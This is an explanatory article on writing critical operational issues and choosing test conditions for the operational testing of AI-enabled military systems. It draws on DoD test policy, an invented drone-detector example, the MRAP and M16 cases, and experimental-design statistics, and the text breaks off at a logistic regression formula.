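# Critical operational issues in the operational testing of AI-enabled systems across a range of conditions

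## What operational testing is and what a critical operational issue asks

Operational testing is the stage of military procurement in which ordinary troops use a new system in the field, under conditions close to combat, so that an independent evaluator can judge whether it helps them carry out their mission. It usually follows years of engineering tests, and its results inform the decision to buy the system in quantity or to field it. In the United States, testers organise the work around a few decisive questions called critical operational issues. Examples are whether a unit with a particular radar can see an attack coming early enough to respond, and whether a vehicle will keep running through a week of operations.

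Testers ask the same kind of question about AI-enabled systems, which rely wholly or partly on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a drone whose software picks out vehicles in video. Most public documents on the subject come from the US Department of Defense (DoD). In Manual 5000.101, DoD (2024) warns that AI models are often complex and partly random, and that their performance commonly depends on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. A good result in one valley in June is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in another valley in December.

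### The test in law

In section 139 of Title 10 of the United States Code, as published on GovInfo, Congress defines operational test and evaluation as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon, a piece of equipment or a munition, or of a key component of one, together with the evaluation of the results. The purpose is to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". This definition excludes laboratory trials, demonstrations with no opponent, and tests in which the company's own engineers take the place of typical users. Tests based only on computer models, simulations or document analysis do not count either, according to the summary of section 4171 in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a commercial edition of the code.

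Developmental testing, by contrast, serves the people who build the system. It measures technical performance, checks whether the design meets its specification, and finds faults while a redesign is still affordable. The contractor and the government's programme office run most of it, often with engineers operating the system, and they may test a single component or a prototype that is still changing.

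Operational tests have stricter requirements. In Instruction 5000.98, DoD (2024) assigns them to an operational test agency, a government body independent of the developer, and requires trained operators. The system tested must be the production version or closely represent it. Its hardware must be made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the maker will use for the fielded system. Its software must be tested with the programs and computers that units will receive, along with the supporting networks and cyber defences. Contractor staff may take part only to the extent that they will operate, maintain or support the system in real missions.

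Developmental and operational testing overlap in practice. DoD wants the agencies to use data from developmental tests wherever the data are good enough, and has them set up a formal scoring process to decide which data qualify. A later change to the hardware or software can disqualify data that once passed. The dedicated operational test has to cover whatever earlier testing leaves unresolved.

Each military department has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which reports directly to the head of the service rather than to the officials who manage the programme. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), or "test director" for short, is above these agencies. Under section 139, the test director is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President must give both Houses of Congress the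 reasons for any removal.

The test director oversees operational tests but does not run them. The director's office keeps a list of systems under its oversight, which includes the largest programmes and others it selects, for instance because Congress takes a strong interest in them. Operational testing of a listed system may not begin until the director has approved the plan. If testers lose required data or fail to collect them, the test stays incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. Afterwards, the agency and the director's staff analyse the results separately. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the director has reported on its initial operational test to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees. The director cannot veto further production, but acquisition officials weigh the report before deciding. For systems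 not on the list, the acquisition official in charge of the programme approves the test strategy.

Evaluators must judge up to four attributes, which DoD defines in the same instruction. *Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions despite enemy interference, a crowded radio spectrum, and regulatory limits on airspace or frequencies. Because the definition covers the whole unit, a superb sensor scores badly if its operators cannot keep up with it. *Operational suitability* is the degree to which the force can put the system into the field and keep it there, and it includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, logistics and the fit between the system and its users. *Survivability* is the ability of the system and its crew to come through an attack and resume the mission, whether by avoiding the hit, withstanding it or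 recovering from it. *Lethality* applies to weapons and other offensive tools, and is the degree to which they can destroy or disable a target.

### From mission to question to data

A critical operational issue is a question about effectiveness or suitability that operational testing must answer before anyone can judge whether the system can perform its mission. A question is critical only if an unsatisfactory answer would put the mission at significant risk. A long-standing example of an effectiveness question in US acquisition guidance is whether the system will detect the threat in combat at a range that leaves time to engage it. The equivalent example for suitability is whether the system will be safe to operate in combat.

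Neither example contains a number. The required range depends on the enemy's speed and the time the crew needs to react, so the standard has to come from the mission. The Army pairs its issues with criteria for this reason, and its testing pamphlet has a chapter on developing and approving both, as the military equipment blog Soldier Systems reported.

To answer such a question, testers choose measures, which are quantities recorded in the test that bear on the issue, and decide what data to collect for them. Suppose a reconnaissance troop has to warn its brigade of vehicles coming up a valley at least ten minutes before they arrive, and it receives a drone with software that flags vehicles in the video. The issue is whether the troop, using the drone, can report approaching vehicles early enough for the brigade to act. One measure is the share of vehicles that the troop reports at least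 ten minutes ahead, and another is the number of false reports per hour. Testers record the true position of every vehicle from trackers and the time of every report from the radio log, along with the light, the weather and the name of the crew on duty.

DOT&E's *TEMP Format Part III*, part of an older guidebook for writing test plans, describes the same chain in more technical terms. Planners were to start from the goal of the test in its mission context, link it to the "response variables" that express mission success, and identify the factors that affect those variables, such as light or terrain. They would then design a test that deliberately varies those factors across the conditions of use. The guidebook also advised them to concentrate on the subset of measures critical to the verdict. A test team can instrument nearly everything, but if the measures aren't chosen to answer a question,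 the evaluator has to decide afterwards how to use them.

A critical operational issue differs from a technical requirement, although programmes often track both in the test and evaluation master plan, the overall plan for a programme's testing. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, says the plan relates the schedule and resources to several distinct things: the performance requirements in the capability document, the critical operational issues, and the critical technical parameters that the chief developmental tester draws up.

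The drone example shows why they need separate entries. Suppose the specification requires the software to flag 90 percent of the vehicles in view. On a night trial, 40 vehicles drive up the valley and the software flags 38, or 95 percent, so it meets the requirement. But it also flags sheds and boulders, so the crew has to check every alert, and only 26 reports, or 65 percent, reach the brigade in time. The brigade may well find that too low. Conversely, if enemy vehicles travel in columns of ten, software that flags only 80 percent of them fails the specification but may still warn the brigade of every column.

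DOT&E's *Mission Focused Evaluation*, from the same older guidance, says that testing should give opportunities to check the documented requirements, but that its ultimate purpose is to demonstrate how the system performs in its expected environment. Effectiveness there includes how the system, its operators and the other systems around it interact. Specifications are still useful because they are easy to check and a contractor can be held to them, whereas a contract for a camera can't require that "the brigade had time to act". But they are estimates, made years earlier, of what the mission would need.

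The best-known American lesson on this point comes from the M16 rifle. In the mid-1960s the Army sent an early version, the XM16E1, to Vietnam, where it jammed in combat, often because a spent cartridge case stuck in the chamber. The designers had developed the rifle with cartridges that held one type of propellant, but the Army then approved another, called ball powder, for mass production. Ball powder made the rifle cycle faster and left more residue. When Colt, the manufacturer, had trouble getting rifles through the acceptance tests with the new cartridges, the Army let it test with the old type, while troops in Vietnam kept receiving ball powder. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee reported much of this in 1967.

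The powder was only one cause of the failures. The chambers lacked chrome plating and corroded in the humidity, and many soldiers had neither cleaning kits nor proper instruction in their use. This strengthens the case for operational testing, because a factory acceptance test could not combine these causes. A field test could have done so with ordinary infantry, the ammunition and cleaning gear on issue, and a few weeks of tropical weather. The critical operational issue could have been, "Can a squad keep its rifles firing through a mission with the supplies it will actually have?" AI-enabled systems can fail in a similar way when the images from a fielded camera differ from those on which the developer trained and checked the model.

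### The governing documents

Most of the current American rules are in three documents, all in effect since December 9, 2024. Instruction 5000.98 sets the general policy for operational testing and for live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality with real or surrogate threats and targets. It replaced the corresponding parts of Instruction 5000.89, the general test policy that DoD (2020) issued. In Manual 5000.100, DoD (2024) prescribes how programmes write their test strategies. Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Instruction 5000.98 mistakenly cites the AI manual as "Manual 5000.97", a number that belongs to an instruction on digital engineering.

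The term "critical operational issue" is rare in these texts, although it is central to operational testing. It appears once in Manual 5000.100, in a table for urgent programmes, which must field something in less than two years. Their testing has to be "rigorous enough to rapidly evaluate critical operational issues". The term does not appear in Manual 5000.101.

Every test strategy must instead contain an *integrated decision support key*. This is a matrix that lists the decisions ahead, such as whether to begin production, and matches each one with the relevant measures and evaluation criteria and the test events or simulations that will supply the data. The key does part of the same job as a critical operational issue, since planners must say in advance what each test is for. But the key starts from the programme's schedule of decisions, whereas a critical operational issue starts from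 the unit's mission and states what must be true for the mission to succeed. A strategy can have both, and the manual does require a description of the missions, the users and the concept of employment (the plan for how a unit will use the system). However, a planner who fills in the key without first writing the critical operational issues could satisfy the format and still produce a list of measures that nobody has tied to a mission.

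The AI manual covers only some AI-enabled systems. DoD defines these as any system, software, hardware, application or tool that operates in whole or in part using AI. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature in that area. It expressly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward; generative AI, which produces text, images or code; and "other advanced types of AI". DoD intends to update the manual when test procedures for these mature.

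That leaves out the kind of AI that has advanced fastest since 2024. Instruction 5000.98 covers systems bought through the normal acquisition process whatever technology they contain, so a planning assistant built on a large language model must still be tested in the field, but its testers have no AI-specific procedure to follow. The boundary is slightly blurred, because the manual's examples of things that can push a system outside its expected bounds include hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

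All three documents have remained in place since the Pentagon began using the name Department of War (DoW) on its newer documents. The DoW list of instructions, which runs to late August 2026, still has 5000.98 under its original date, with no amendment. The companion list of manuals, with entries as late as February 2026, has 5000.100 and 5000.101 unchanged as well. The documents do face pressure for revision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including that policy should require iterative testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

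Manual 5000.100 directs test planners to draw on documents from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process the armed forces used to set out what they needed from new equipment. The department replaced that process in January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, so planners now work from a manual that refers to documents from a defunct process.

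## Writing the issues and choosing the range of conditions for an AI-enabled system

The Pentagon-wide documents hardly use the term "critical operational issue", so practical instructions for writing one have to come from the armed services. The Navy's operational test agency, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, publishes its instructions in the *MBTD / IEF Checklist*, which describes a procedure called mission-based test design. The procedure covers ships, aircraft and software in general, and a team testing an AI-enabled system has to adapt it in a few places.

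### From the mission to the conditions

A team first draws a boundary around the system. The boundary includes the hardware and software that the Navy is buying, along with their manuals, training and logistics. It excludes existing radios, ships and networks, even if the system can't work without them. The team then uses the concept of employment to identify the missions that the system affects. Each mission normally becomes one effectiveness issue, but if operators would do much the same work in several missions, the team keeps only the most demanding. Suitability has four standard issues: reliability, maintainability, logistics supportability and availability. The team drops any that doesn't apply, such as maintainability for a system that needs no maintenance.

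The wording of a critical operational issue has to match what the system contributes. A new destroyer may have to carry out a whole mission, but a mine-hunting sonar supports only part of one, so its issue should cover that part.

Next the team divides each mission into tasks, wording each as something people do with the system. If it splits a task into subtasks, these must cover the whole task, because the team assigns conditions and measures only to the lowest-level tasks. It marks a few tasks as critical, meaning that failure in any of them could lead to an unsatisfactory answer on the issue.

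The Operational Test and Evaluation Force defines conditions as aspects of the real world that affect a system's performance or influence what operators do. For each lowest-level task, the team asks what could change the result. Every condition needs levels or a range. For example, a target might be small (a drone) or large (an aircraft), and altitude might run from 50 to 1,000 feet. Numbers are better than labels such as "easy" and "hard", which two reviewers can interpret differently. The list does not have to be complete, and teams can leave out conditions that are unlikely to matter, such as sunspots.

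Testers then choose the measures. Some come from the requirements document, with a threshold attached, and others come from tactics manuals or specifications. If none of these covers a task, testers write their own measure, but they may not set a threshold for it themselves. Unless the office that sponsors the requirement approves one, they enter "No Threshold". A ship's stopping distance from full speed is one such measure, which testers still record and report.

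For each measure, the team lists the raw data, including its unit and source. The time and description of each fault qualify because they can be logged in the field, but "number of failures" does not, because a scoring board decides afterwards which faults count.

Finally, the team picks the conditions it will vary on purpose, which become the factors of the test. It can set some conditions, such as jamming, but can only record others, such as sea state. A condition that testers can only record may still matter most.

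The Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering and Integration Guidance and Procedures* (2019) sets out a similar ten-step process, from missions and tasks through success factors and critical conditions to scoring criteria. Analysts score each task as if every task before it had fully succeeded. This rule helps them find the weakest task, but it needs care in an operational test because a critical operational issue concerns the whole sequence of tasks. If a sensor detects 90 percent of targets, its operators correctly report 80 percent of those, and the network delivers 95 percent of the reports on time, the commander receives correct, timely reports on only about 68 percent of the targets.

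### An invented example: the drone and its operator

This invented example expands on the drone in the valley. The drone's camera feeds a detector, which is software trained on labelled images to recognise vehicles. The detector flags each likely vehicle on a screen, and an operator decides what to report by radio. The critical operational issue is, "Can the unit find and report enemy vehicles in time for the commander to act?" "In time" still means at least ten minutes before the vehicles arrive.

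The troop's tasks are to position the drone, watch the video, check each alert, look for vehicles that the detector has missed, and send the report. Flagging vehicles is harder to include because the software does it, and the Navy wants tasks that people perform. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force allows a system task in rare cases, when complex system logic enables the mission and can't be described as an operator action. Flagging seems to qualify, and listing it as a separate task lets testers tell whether a report was late because the detector missed a vehicle or because the operator was slow.

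The test uses the same two measures as the valley example, timely reports and false reports. To trace delays, testers now also log the time of every flag and the operator's response to it. Nobody at the screen knows when a vehicle has been missed, so the data sheet has no entry for missed vehicles. An analyst finds them later by comparing the vehicles' tracker data with the reports.

The team expects five factors to matter most.

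| Factor | Levels | Possible effect on the detector | Possible effect on the operator | Can testers set it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | Low contrast, long shadows | Slower recognition, fatigue | Yes, by the schedule |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog | Blurred outlines, drops on the lens | Same blur, though dust or headlights may give a vehicle away | No, but they can choose the site and season |
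| Terrain | Desert, farmland, town | Sheds and parked cars resemble targets | Civilian traffic to sort out | Yes, by the site |
| Concealment | None, camouflage | Broken outlines | Harder to spot, but wheel tracks may help | Yes |
| Operator workload | One feed, four feeds | None directly | Less time for each alert | Yes |

These levels make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, too many to repeat several times each in the field, so the team will have to sample them. It first removes any that cannot occur, such as the Navy's example of arctic terrain in hot weather. It keeps fog in the desert because some coastal deserts have it.

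The terms in the table still need definitions. Fog could mean visibility below one kilometre, and dusk could mean the half-hour after sunset. Testers can't schedule fog the way they can schedule a night run, but they can test where fog is common in the month of the test and record the visibility on every run.

### What AI changes

The issue does not mention AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports leaving it out because the use of AI is a design choice and should not be a requirement in itself. The same question could also be asked about a troop with binoculars, so testers can put both troops through the same trial.

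The detector's accuracy is therefore only one input to the answer. Suppose it finds 90 percent of vehicles over both desert and town, but raises 5 false alerts an hour on each feed over the desert and 60 over the town. An operator needs 20 seconds to check an alert. With one feed over the town, false alerts take up 20 minutes of every hour. With four feeds they would take 80 minutes, so alerts for real vehicles would wait in a growing queue. Over the desert, false alerts from four feeds would take less than 7 minutes an hour. A test with only one feed, or only over the desert, would miss the problem.

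DoD Manual 5000.101 also requires test agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both across its operating envelope (the range of conditions in which it should perform as expected) and when it leaves that envelope. Users must be able to recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it spoils the mission. Evaluators also consider interpretability, which is the degree to which people can interpret the model's decisions, and human-machine teaming, which is how well people and the model work together. They check how often the system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds, and whether users have adequate instructions.

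The operator may see no sign that the drone has left its envelope. As fog thickens, the detector may stop flagging anything, and the screen then looks the same as it would over an empty valley. An operator who knows this will search by eye or tell the commander that the troop can no longer confirm whether the valley is clear, but one who doesn't will report that it is clear. Testers can find out which is more likely only by flying in fog and recording what the operator does.

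DoD's list also includes system safety, with examples that concern harm to users, equipment and other systems. But if the brigade fires based on the troop's reports, a false report can lead it to kill a farmer on his tractor, so a safety evaluation limited to the drone and its crew would be too narrow.

None of these topics can replace the issue itself, because an operator may predict the detector's behavior perfectly and still report too late. Few of the topics have an agreed pass mark, so under the Navy's scheme most would enter the plan as measures with no threshold, such as the time an operator takes to notice that the detector has stopped working in fog.

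DoD also draws on its five ethical principles for AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These are harder to measure, and DoD concedes in its guidebook that quantifiable metrics for them are not well established. The guidebook lists only four of the principles, leaving out "equitable".

AI also changes where testers should look for factors. Experienced scouts know what makes vehicles hard to see, so they will readily name fog and camouflage. They are less likely to think of a new camera lens, heavier video compression, or a higher flight path that shrinks each vehicle to a few pixels. A person may barely notice such changes, but a model that wasn't trained on them may fail. The Navy is right to rely on mission experts, but for this system the team also needs people who know how the model was trained. DoD requires AI experts on the test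 planning team.

Training data can help testers choose which conditions to test. DoD requires programme managers to give test agencies access to the data, and test plans must detail how the training and test data are related, for instance in their coverage of expected operating conditions. Suppose the drone's developer used 200,000 labelled images. Testers sort them by factor and find 90,000 of the desert by day, 300 of towns at dusk, and none of farmland under snow. DoD suggests checking for combinations of features as well as single ones, because a collection may have many images of towns and many taken at dusk, but almost none of towns at dusk.

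Such a count only suggests where the detector might fail. The detector may cope with snow it has never seen, and it may fail in the desert if all 90,000 desert images came from one week at one test range. Testers should also choose the range of conditions from the mission before they open the developer's files. Otherwise they will limit the range to what the developer happened to photograph. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Air Force and Space Force, models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A test that avoids such conditions is therefore unrepresentative.

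### Which conditions belong in the range

DoD requires test agencies to define the operational space, collect evidence, and give a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. The evidence and rationale they need therefore depend on how large a space they define.

Choosing the conditions naturally starts with the expected missions. Navy teams check their conditions against the areas named in war plans, at all times of year. A system for a troop bound for northern Europe needs testing in farmland, fog and long winter nights more than in desert. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force then has the team rate each level of a condition by how often units will meet it and how much it changes performance. If several levels are common and the effect is at least moderate, testers vary the condition across all of them. For a rare level, they only run a demonstration, perhaps one or two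 runs to see whether the system works. If a condition has little effect, they hold it constant or just record it.

An enemy can change how often the system meets a given condition. Fog may cover a valley on one morning in ten, but an opponent who learns that a drone sees poorly in fog will choose that morning to move. Weather records then understate how often enemy vehicles will move in fog. Camouflage nets are cheap, and an enemy who knows that drones are overhead will use them. For conditions that an enemy can choose or create, testers have to consider what a sensible opponent would do once the system is in service.

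The Navy's grid also has no column for the consequences of failure, so a rare level never gets more than a demonstration, even if failure there would be a disaster. If an armoured column could overrun the brigade on a foggy night, that combination should get more runs than its frequency alone would justify. Some conditions where failure would be grave are too dangerous or too rare to stage, so DoD has planners use simulation for them.

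The concept of employment might forbid the troop to rely on the detector when visibility falls below 500 metres. A vehicle missed at 300 metres' visibility would then not count against the system in the same way. Testers should still fly in those conditions, because crews will not always know the visibility, and DoD wants plans to account for surroundings that may push a system outside its expected bounds. Restrictions can also leave an operational need unmet. If fog is common and the brigade has no other means of watching the valley, excluding fog from the concept improves the system's score, but the brigade still cannot watch the valley in fog.

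Testing in a narrow range of conditions can hide a system's weaknesses, as the US military learned with its mine-resistant ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles. It bought them in a hurry to shield crews from roadside bombs and mines in Iraq and Afghanistan. The programme office planned to test them only against explosives of the size set in the *key performance parameters*, the requirements that a programme's sponsors single out as most important. Those charges were smaller than the threats already known in both countries, according to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2016. DOT&E insisted on larger charges like those documented in combat.

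The new physical tests exposed significant vulnerabilities and stark differences between vehicle models in how well they protected their crews as the charges grew. DOT&E reported this to commanders despite resistance from the Army, and the programme developed changes for vehicles already in the field and for later production. This is DOT&E's account of its own intervention, and its view that the changes probably saved lives is an estimate.

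These vehicles had met their requirement. In its report for fiscal year 2008, DOT&E rated two versions of the Cougar, one of the MRAP models, as survivable "against the requirement threats". That was accurate, but crews could not tell from the rating whether the vehicles would protect them against a bomb larger than those in the requirement.

Terrain could change the answer too. The programme had bought the Dash, a smaller and lighter version of another model, because it wanted a more mobile vehicle than those it had. After trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in December 2009, DOT&E judged the Dash not operationally effective for the war in Afghanistan because it could not handle cross-country terrain. The Cougar had the off-road mobility that units needed there.

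The MRAP example does not depend on AI, but the same mistake is easy to make with an AI-enabled detector. A detector requirement written around vehicles parked in the open would be like the MRAP requirement written around a small explosive charge. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force tells its teams to justify their choice of conditions by relevance to operations, and it rejects outright the justification "Because the CDD said so" (the CDD is the capability document that holds the requirements).

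### Repairing badly written issues

One possible question is "Does the detector achieve at least 90 percent recall?", where recall is the share of the vehicles present that the model finds. The question is clear and easy to answer, but a yes would not show that enough reports reach the brigade in time. In the valley example, too few did, even though the software met its specification.

The Army once set requirements of this kind for a family of sensors meant to warn infantry brigades of enemy activity. Some of the sensors only had to produce images recognisable as human faces at set distances, and the Army specified no expected detection range or probability of detection. DOT&E reports that when the Army tested the sensors under realistic conditions against a capable opponent, enemy soldiers could easily spot the large antennas that sent the images back. Many sensors that met the requirement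 were of no use to soldiers, and the Army cancelled the unnecessary parts of the programme.

The critical operational issue should be whether the unit can find and report vehicles in time, with recall kept as a supporting measure. Recall fits the Navy's "DT Only" category, which covers measures that matter to operational testers but rely only on data from developmental tests.

"Can the unit detect vehicles?" has a different fault. It names no conditions, so one success on a sunny afternoon would justify a yes. A complete version might read, "Can the unit find and report enemy vehicles in time for the commander to act, by day, dusk and night, in clear weather, rain and fog, in desert, farmland and town, with and without camouflage, and with one operator watching up to four feeds?" The Navy avoids this length by keeping the question short and tying the conditions to the tasks beneath it. The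 short form of the drone issue works the same way and is safe as long as the table of factors stays with it. But an official who sees only the question and a "yes" in a briefing cannot know whether the test included fog.

The hardest question to fix is "Is the system as good as a human at finding vehicles?" The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook that such comparisons are ambiguous, because they may refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak performance, average performance or the risk of doing badly.

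A hypothetical example shows how the result depends on the conditions and the human baseline. Crews without the detector report 70 percent of vehicles in time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, while crews with it report 90 percent and 40 percent. If four in five missions have clear weather, crews with the detector average 80 percent and crews without it average 68 percent, so the system beats the average human overall. In fog, however, crews with the detector do 20 points worse than crews without it. If the best unaided crew averages 85 percent, the system also does worse overall than the best human.

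According to the guidebook, AI makes the problem worse because human baselines are ill-defined and especially variable on the tasks that AI is likely to take over. An AI system's performance also varies. Fatigue does not affect it, but a slight change in the system's surroundings can disrupt it.

A better question is, "In each listed condition, does a troop with the detector report at least as large a share of vehicles in time as a similar troop with its present equipment?" This compares one unit with another, specifies the baseline, and prevents a good average from hiding poor results in fog. The Navy accepts "as good as a legacy system" as a test objective, and such a comparison can outweigh a missed threshold. The Virginia-class submarine fell short on two key performance parameters in its initial operational test, but it did as well as or better than the older Los Angeles class in every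 mission area, and DOT&E rated it effective and suitable.

Comparing a new system with old equipment does not show whether the new system is good enough for the mission. If the troop with the new system and the troop with the old equipment both report only 30 percent of vehicles in time at night, the new system passes the comparison, but the brigade is still taken by surprise. The plan must therefore keep the standard set by the mission as well as the comparison.

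### A verdict or a description

Testers can answer a critical operational issue by saying whether the system meets a threshold, or by describing the conditions in which it does and does not work.

A verdict is useful because officials have to decide whether to buy the system. Fixing the threshold before the test prevents anyone from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was good enough, and it gives the developer a target.

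But a single verdict depends largely on the mix of conditions chosen when the test is scheduled. With the figures above, the troop with the detector averages 80 percent if four runs in five are in clear weather, and 65 percent if half of them are. Against a threshold of 75 percent, it would pass the first test and fail the second, even though the detector, the crews and the fog are the same in both.

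In DOT&E's *DOTE FY2012* (2015), the test director said that the primary purpose of operational testing is to describe a system's effectiveness and suitability in its combat environment, and that checking thresholds is secondary. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force similarly wants tests to characterise critical tasks across the operational environment, and says that it includes simple tests against a criterion "for completeness". In policy text that DAU reproduces, operational tests serve both to inform fielding decisions and to help warfighters understand a system's capabilities and limitations. A specific description, such as "expect to miss most vehicles in fog", is more useful to a lieutenant than a rating of "operationally effective".

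Describing performance in each condition takes more testing, because each important condition needs enough runs of its own. It can also make responsibility less clear. A system that fails in half its conditions may reach units as one "with limitations", although commanders can seldom choose the weather in which they use it. The Department of Defense sees a benefit in fuller characterisation, since it lets programmes accept a shortfall against one threshold in exchange for better-than-required performance elsewhere, provided that the mission still succeeds. Some of these trades are sensible, such as accepting a shorter detection range for faster reporting, but extra accuracy in sunshine does not help a brigade when the enemy attacks in fog.

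Testers should report the drone's results for each condition before applying the mission's threshold to each condition that matters. Their answer to the issue should then state the exceptions. It would be yes in clear weather but no in fog, when the brigade needs another way to watch the valley. For the MRAPs, a pass at the required charge size would have hidden much of the difference between the models, which the Army and the Marine Corps considered when they chose which vehicles to keep.

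## Sampling the range: what a designed experiment can show

The drone's five factors (light, weather, terrain, concealment and workload) make 108 combinations. A test team may have the troop and the range for only a few weeks, so it has to decide which combinations to fly, how often to fly each one, and what it can conclude about the others. A designed experiment is a plan that fixes these choices in advance so that the team can use the results to answer a particular question.

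### How many trials a claim needs

In the drone test, each trial is one vehicle driving up the valley, and the trial is a success if the brigade gets the report at least ten minutes ahead. Suppose the brigade needs timely reports on at least 95 percent of vehicles, and the troop succeeds in all ten trials. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a troop with a true success rate of only 80 percent would still succeed in all ten about one time in nine.

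Testers allow for luck by reporting a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest true success rate still plausible given the results. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in n independent trials is p^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent lower confidence bound, 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes in ten trials give a bound of 74 percent. A bound of 95 percent requires at least 59 trials with no failures, or 93 with one.

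These 59 trials support a claim only about the conditions they sampled. If the troop flew all of them over desert on clear days, the results don't show how the system performs in fog. If each of the 108 combinations must meet the standard on its own, the team needs 59 × 108 = 6,372 trials, or more than ten months of flying at 20 trials a day.

Even a very good system would probably fail such a test. A troop that succeeds 99 percent of the time in every combination has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Over 6,372 trials it would fail about 64 times, so some combinations would almost certainly miss the standard by chance alone.

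The team could instead draw 59 trials at random from the missions it expects. If all of them succeeded, it could claim an average success rate of at least 95 percent over those missions, but it could not claim the same for foggy nights in particular.

### Nine runs that include every pair

Far fewer runs can be useful if the aim is to find faults. DoD lists combinatorial testing among the methods that operational tests of AI-enabled systems should draw on, and defines it as a technique that aims to test all possible interactions of a system's inputs. In practice, testers choose how many factors to combine at a time. In pairwise testing, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor.

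The method comes from software engineering, where a program often works under each condition alone but fails when two occur together. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, cite studies in which interactions of six or fewer factors triggered most software failures. That finding justifies testing small groups of factors together, though testing only pairs will miss some failures.

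The drone's factors contain 67 different pairs of levels, and nine runs can include them all.

| Run | Light | Weather | Terrain | Concealment | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Desert | None | One |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Farmland | Camouflage | Four |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Town | Camouflage | One |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Farmland | Camouflage | One |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Town | None | Four |
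| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Desert | Camouflage | Four |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Town | Camouflage | Four |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Desert | Camouflage | One |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Farmland | None | Four |

Suppose the software switches on a contrast filter in fog, and the filter uses so much computing power that the screen freezes when the operator has four feeds. Runs 6 and 9 would both expose the fault. If the team instead spent nine runs changing one factor at a time, starting from a clear day over the desert with one feed and no camouflage, it would never combine fog with four feeds, so it would miss the fault.

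Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, note that the number of rows in a table of this kind, called a covering array, rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For example, ten runs can include every pair of settings for 126 on-off switches.

The nine runs include only 90 of the 171 possible combinations of three levels. Only run 9 combines night and fog, and it has no camouflage, so the test would miss a fault that occurs only when night, fog and camouflage are all present. If run 9 fails, the team can't tell whether the cause is fog at night, fog over farmland or something else in that run without flying more runs.

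The nine runs also do not measure rates. Suppose the troop reports 70 percent of vehicles in time in fog with four feeds. Those conditions occur together in two runs in the table, and there is a 49 percent chance that both would succeed and show no sign of a problem. Even nine successes in nine runs would give a lower bound of only 72 percent on the success rate.

This limitation matters more for a detector than for ordinary software. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults are deterministic, so a test that includes the triggering combination will find them. A trained model's behaviour depends partly on how often each combination occurred in its training data. Their pilot study used one public dataset and several classical machine-learning methods, and made some combinations more common in the training data than others. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes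 rose, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Testers therefore cannot rely on the number of foggy images in the training set instead of measuring the success rate in fog.

### Estimating rates with fewer flights

A full factorial design includes all 108 combinations, so two trials of each make 216 trials. Two trials give almost no information about a single combination, but the team can group all the trials in several ways. Grouping them by light gives 72 trials by day, 72 at dusk and 72 at night. Grouping them by weather gives 72 in clear air, 72 in rain and 72 in fog. Each kind of light occurs equally often with each kind of weather, so an uneven share of fog cannot cause a difference between the day and night results.

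The team should also mix up the order of the runs as far as the weather allows. If it flew all the day runs first, the crews would have had more practice by the time they flew at night, and that practice could hide the effect of darkness.

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced subset of the combinations. The team could take the nine combinations of light, weather and terrain in the table above and fly each with and without camouflage, in both cases with one feed and with four. That makes 36 combinations, a third of the full set. Six trials of each again makes 216 trials, but the team has to arrange far fewer different situations.

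Running only a fraction of the combinations causes *aliasing*, which means that the design cannot fully separate one effect from another. In this fraction, every foggy night is over farmland. If the troop does badly there, the team may blame the farmland for a problem caused by fog and darkness together. Testers accept aliasing when they have good reason to think that the joint effect is small, but they may have no such reason with a new detector.

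Before the test, planners should also calculate its *power*, the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Suppose fog cuts the success rate from 90 to 70 percent. With 72 independent trials in clear weather and 72 in fog, a standard statistical test would detect the drop about 86 percent of the time. With 24 trials in each, it would do so only about 41 percent of the time. If fog cut the rate only to 80 percent, the test would usually miss the drop even with 72 trials in each. A finding of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore poor evidence that fog is harmless.

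To estimate the success rate in each combination, analysts commonly fit a logistic regression. It works with odds, so a success rate of 90 percent becomes odds of 9 to 1. In its simplest form, each level of each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, which amounts to adding effects on a logarithmic scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + light + weather + terrain + concealment + workload

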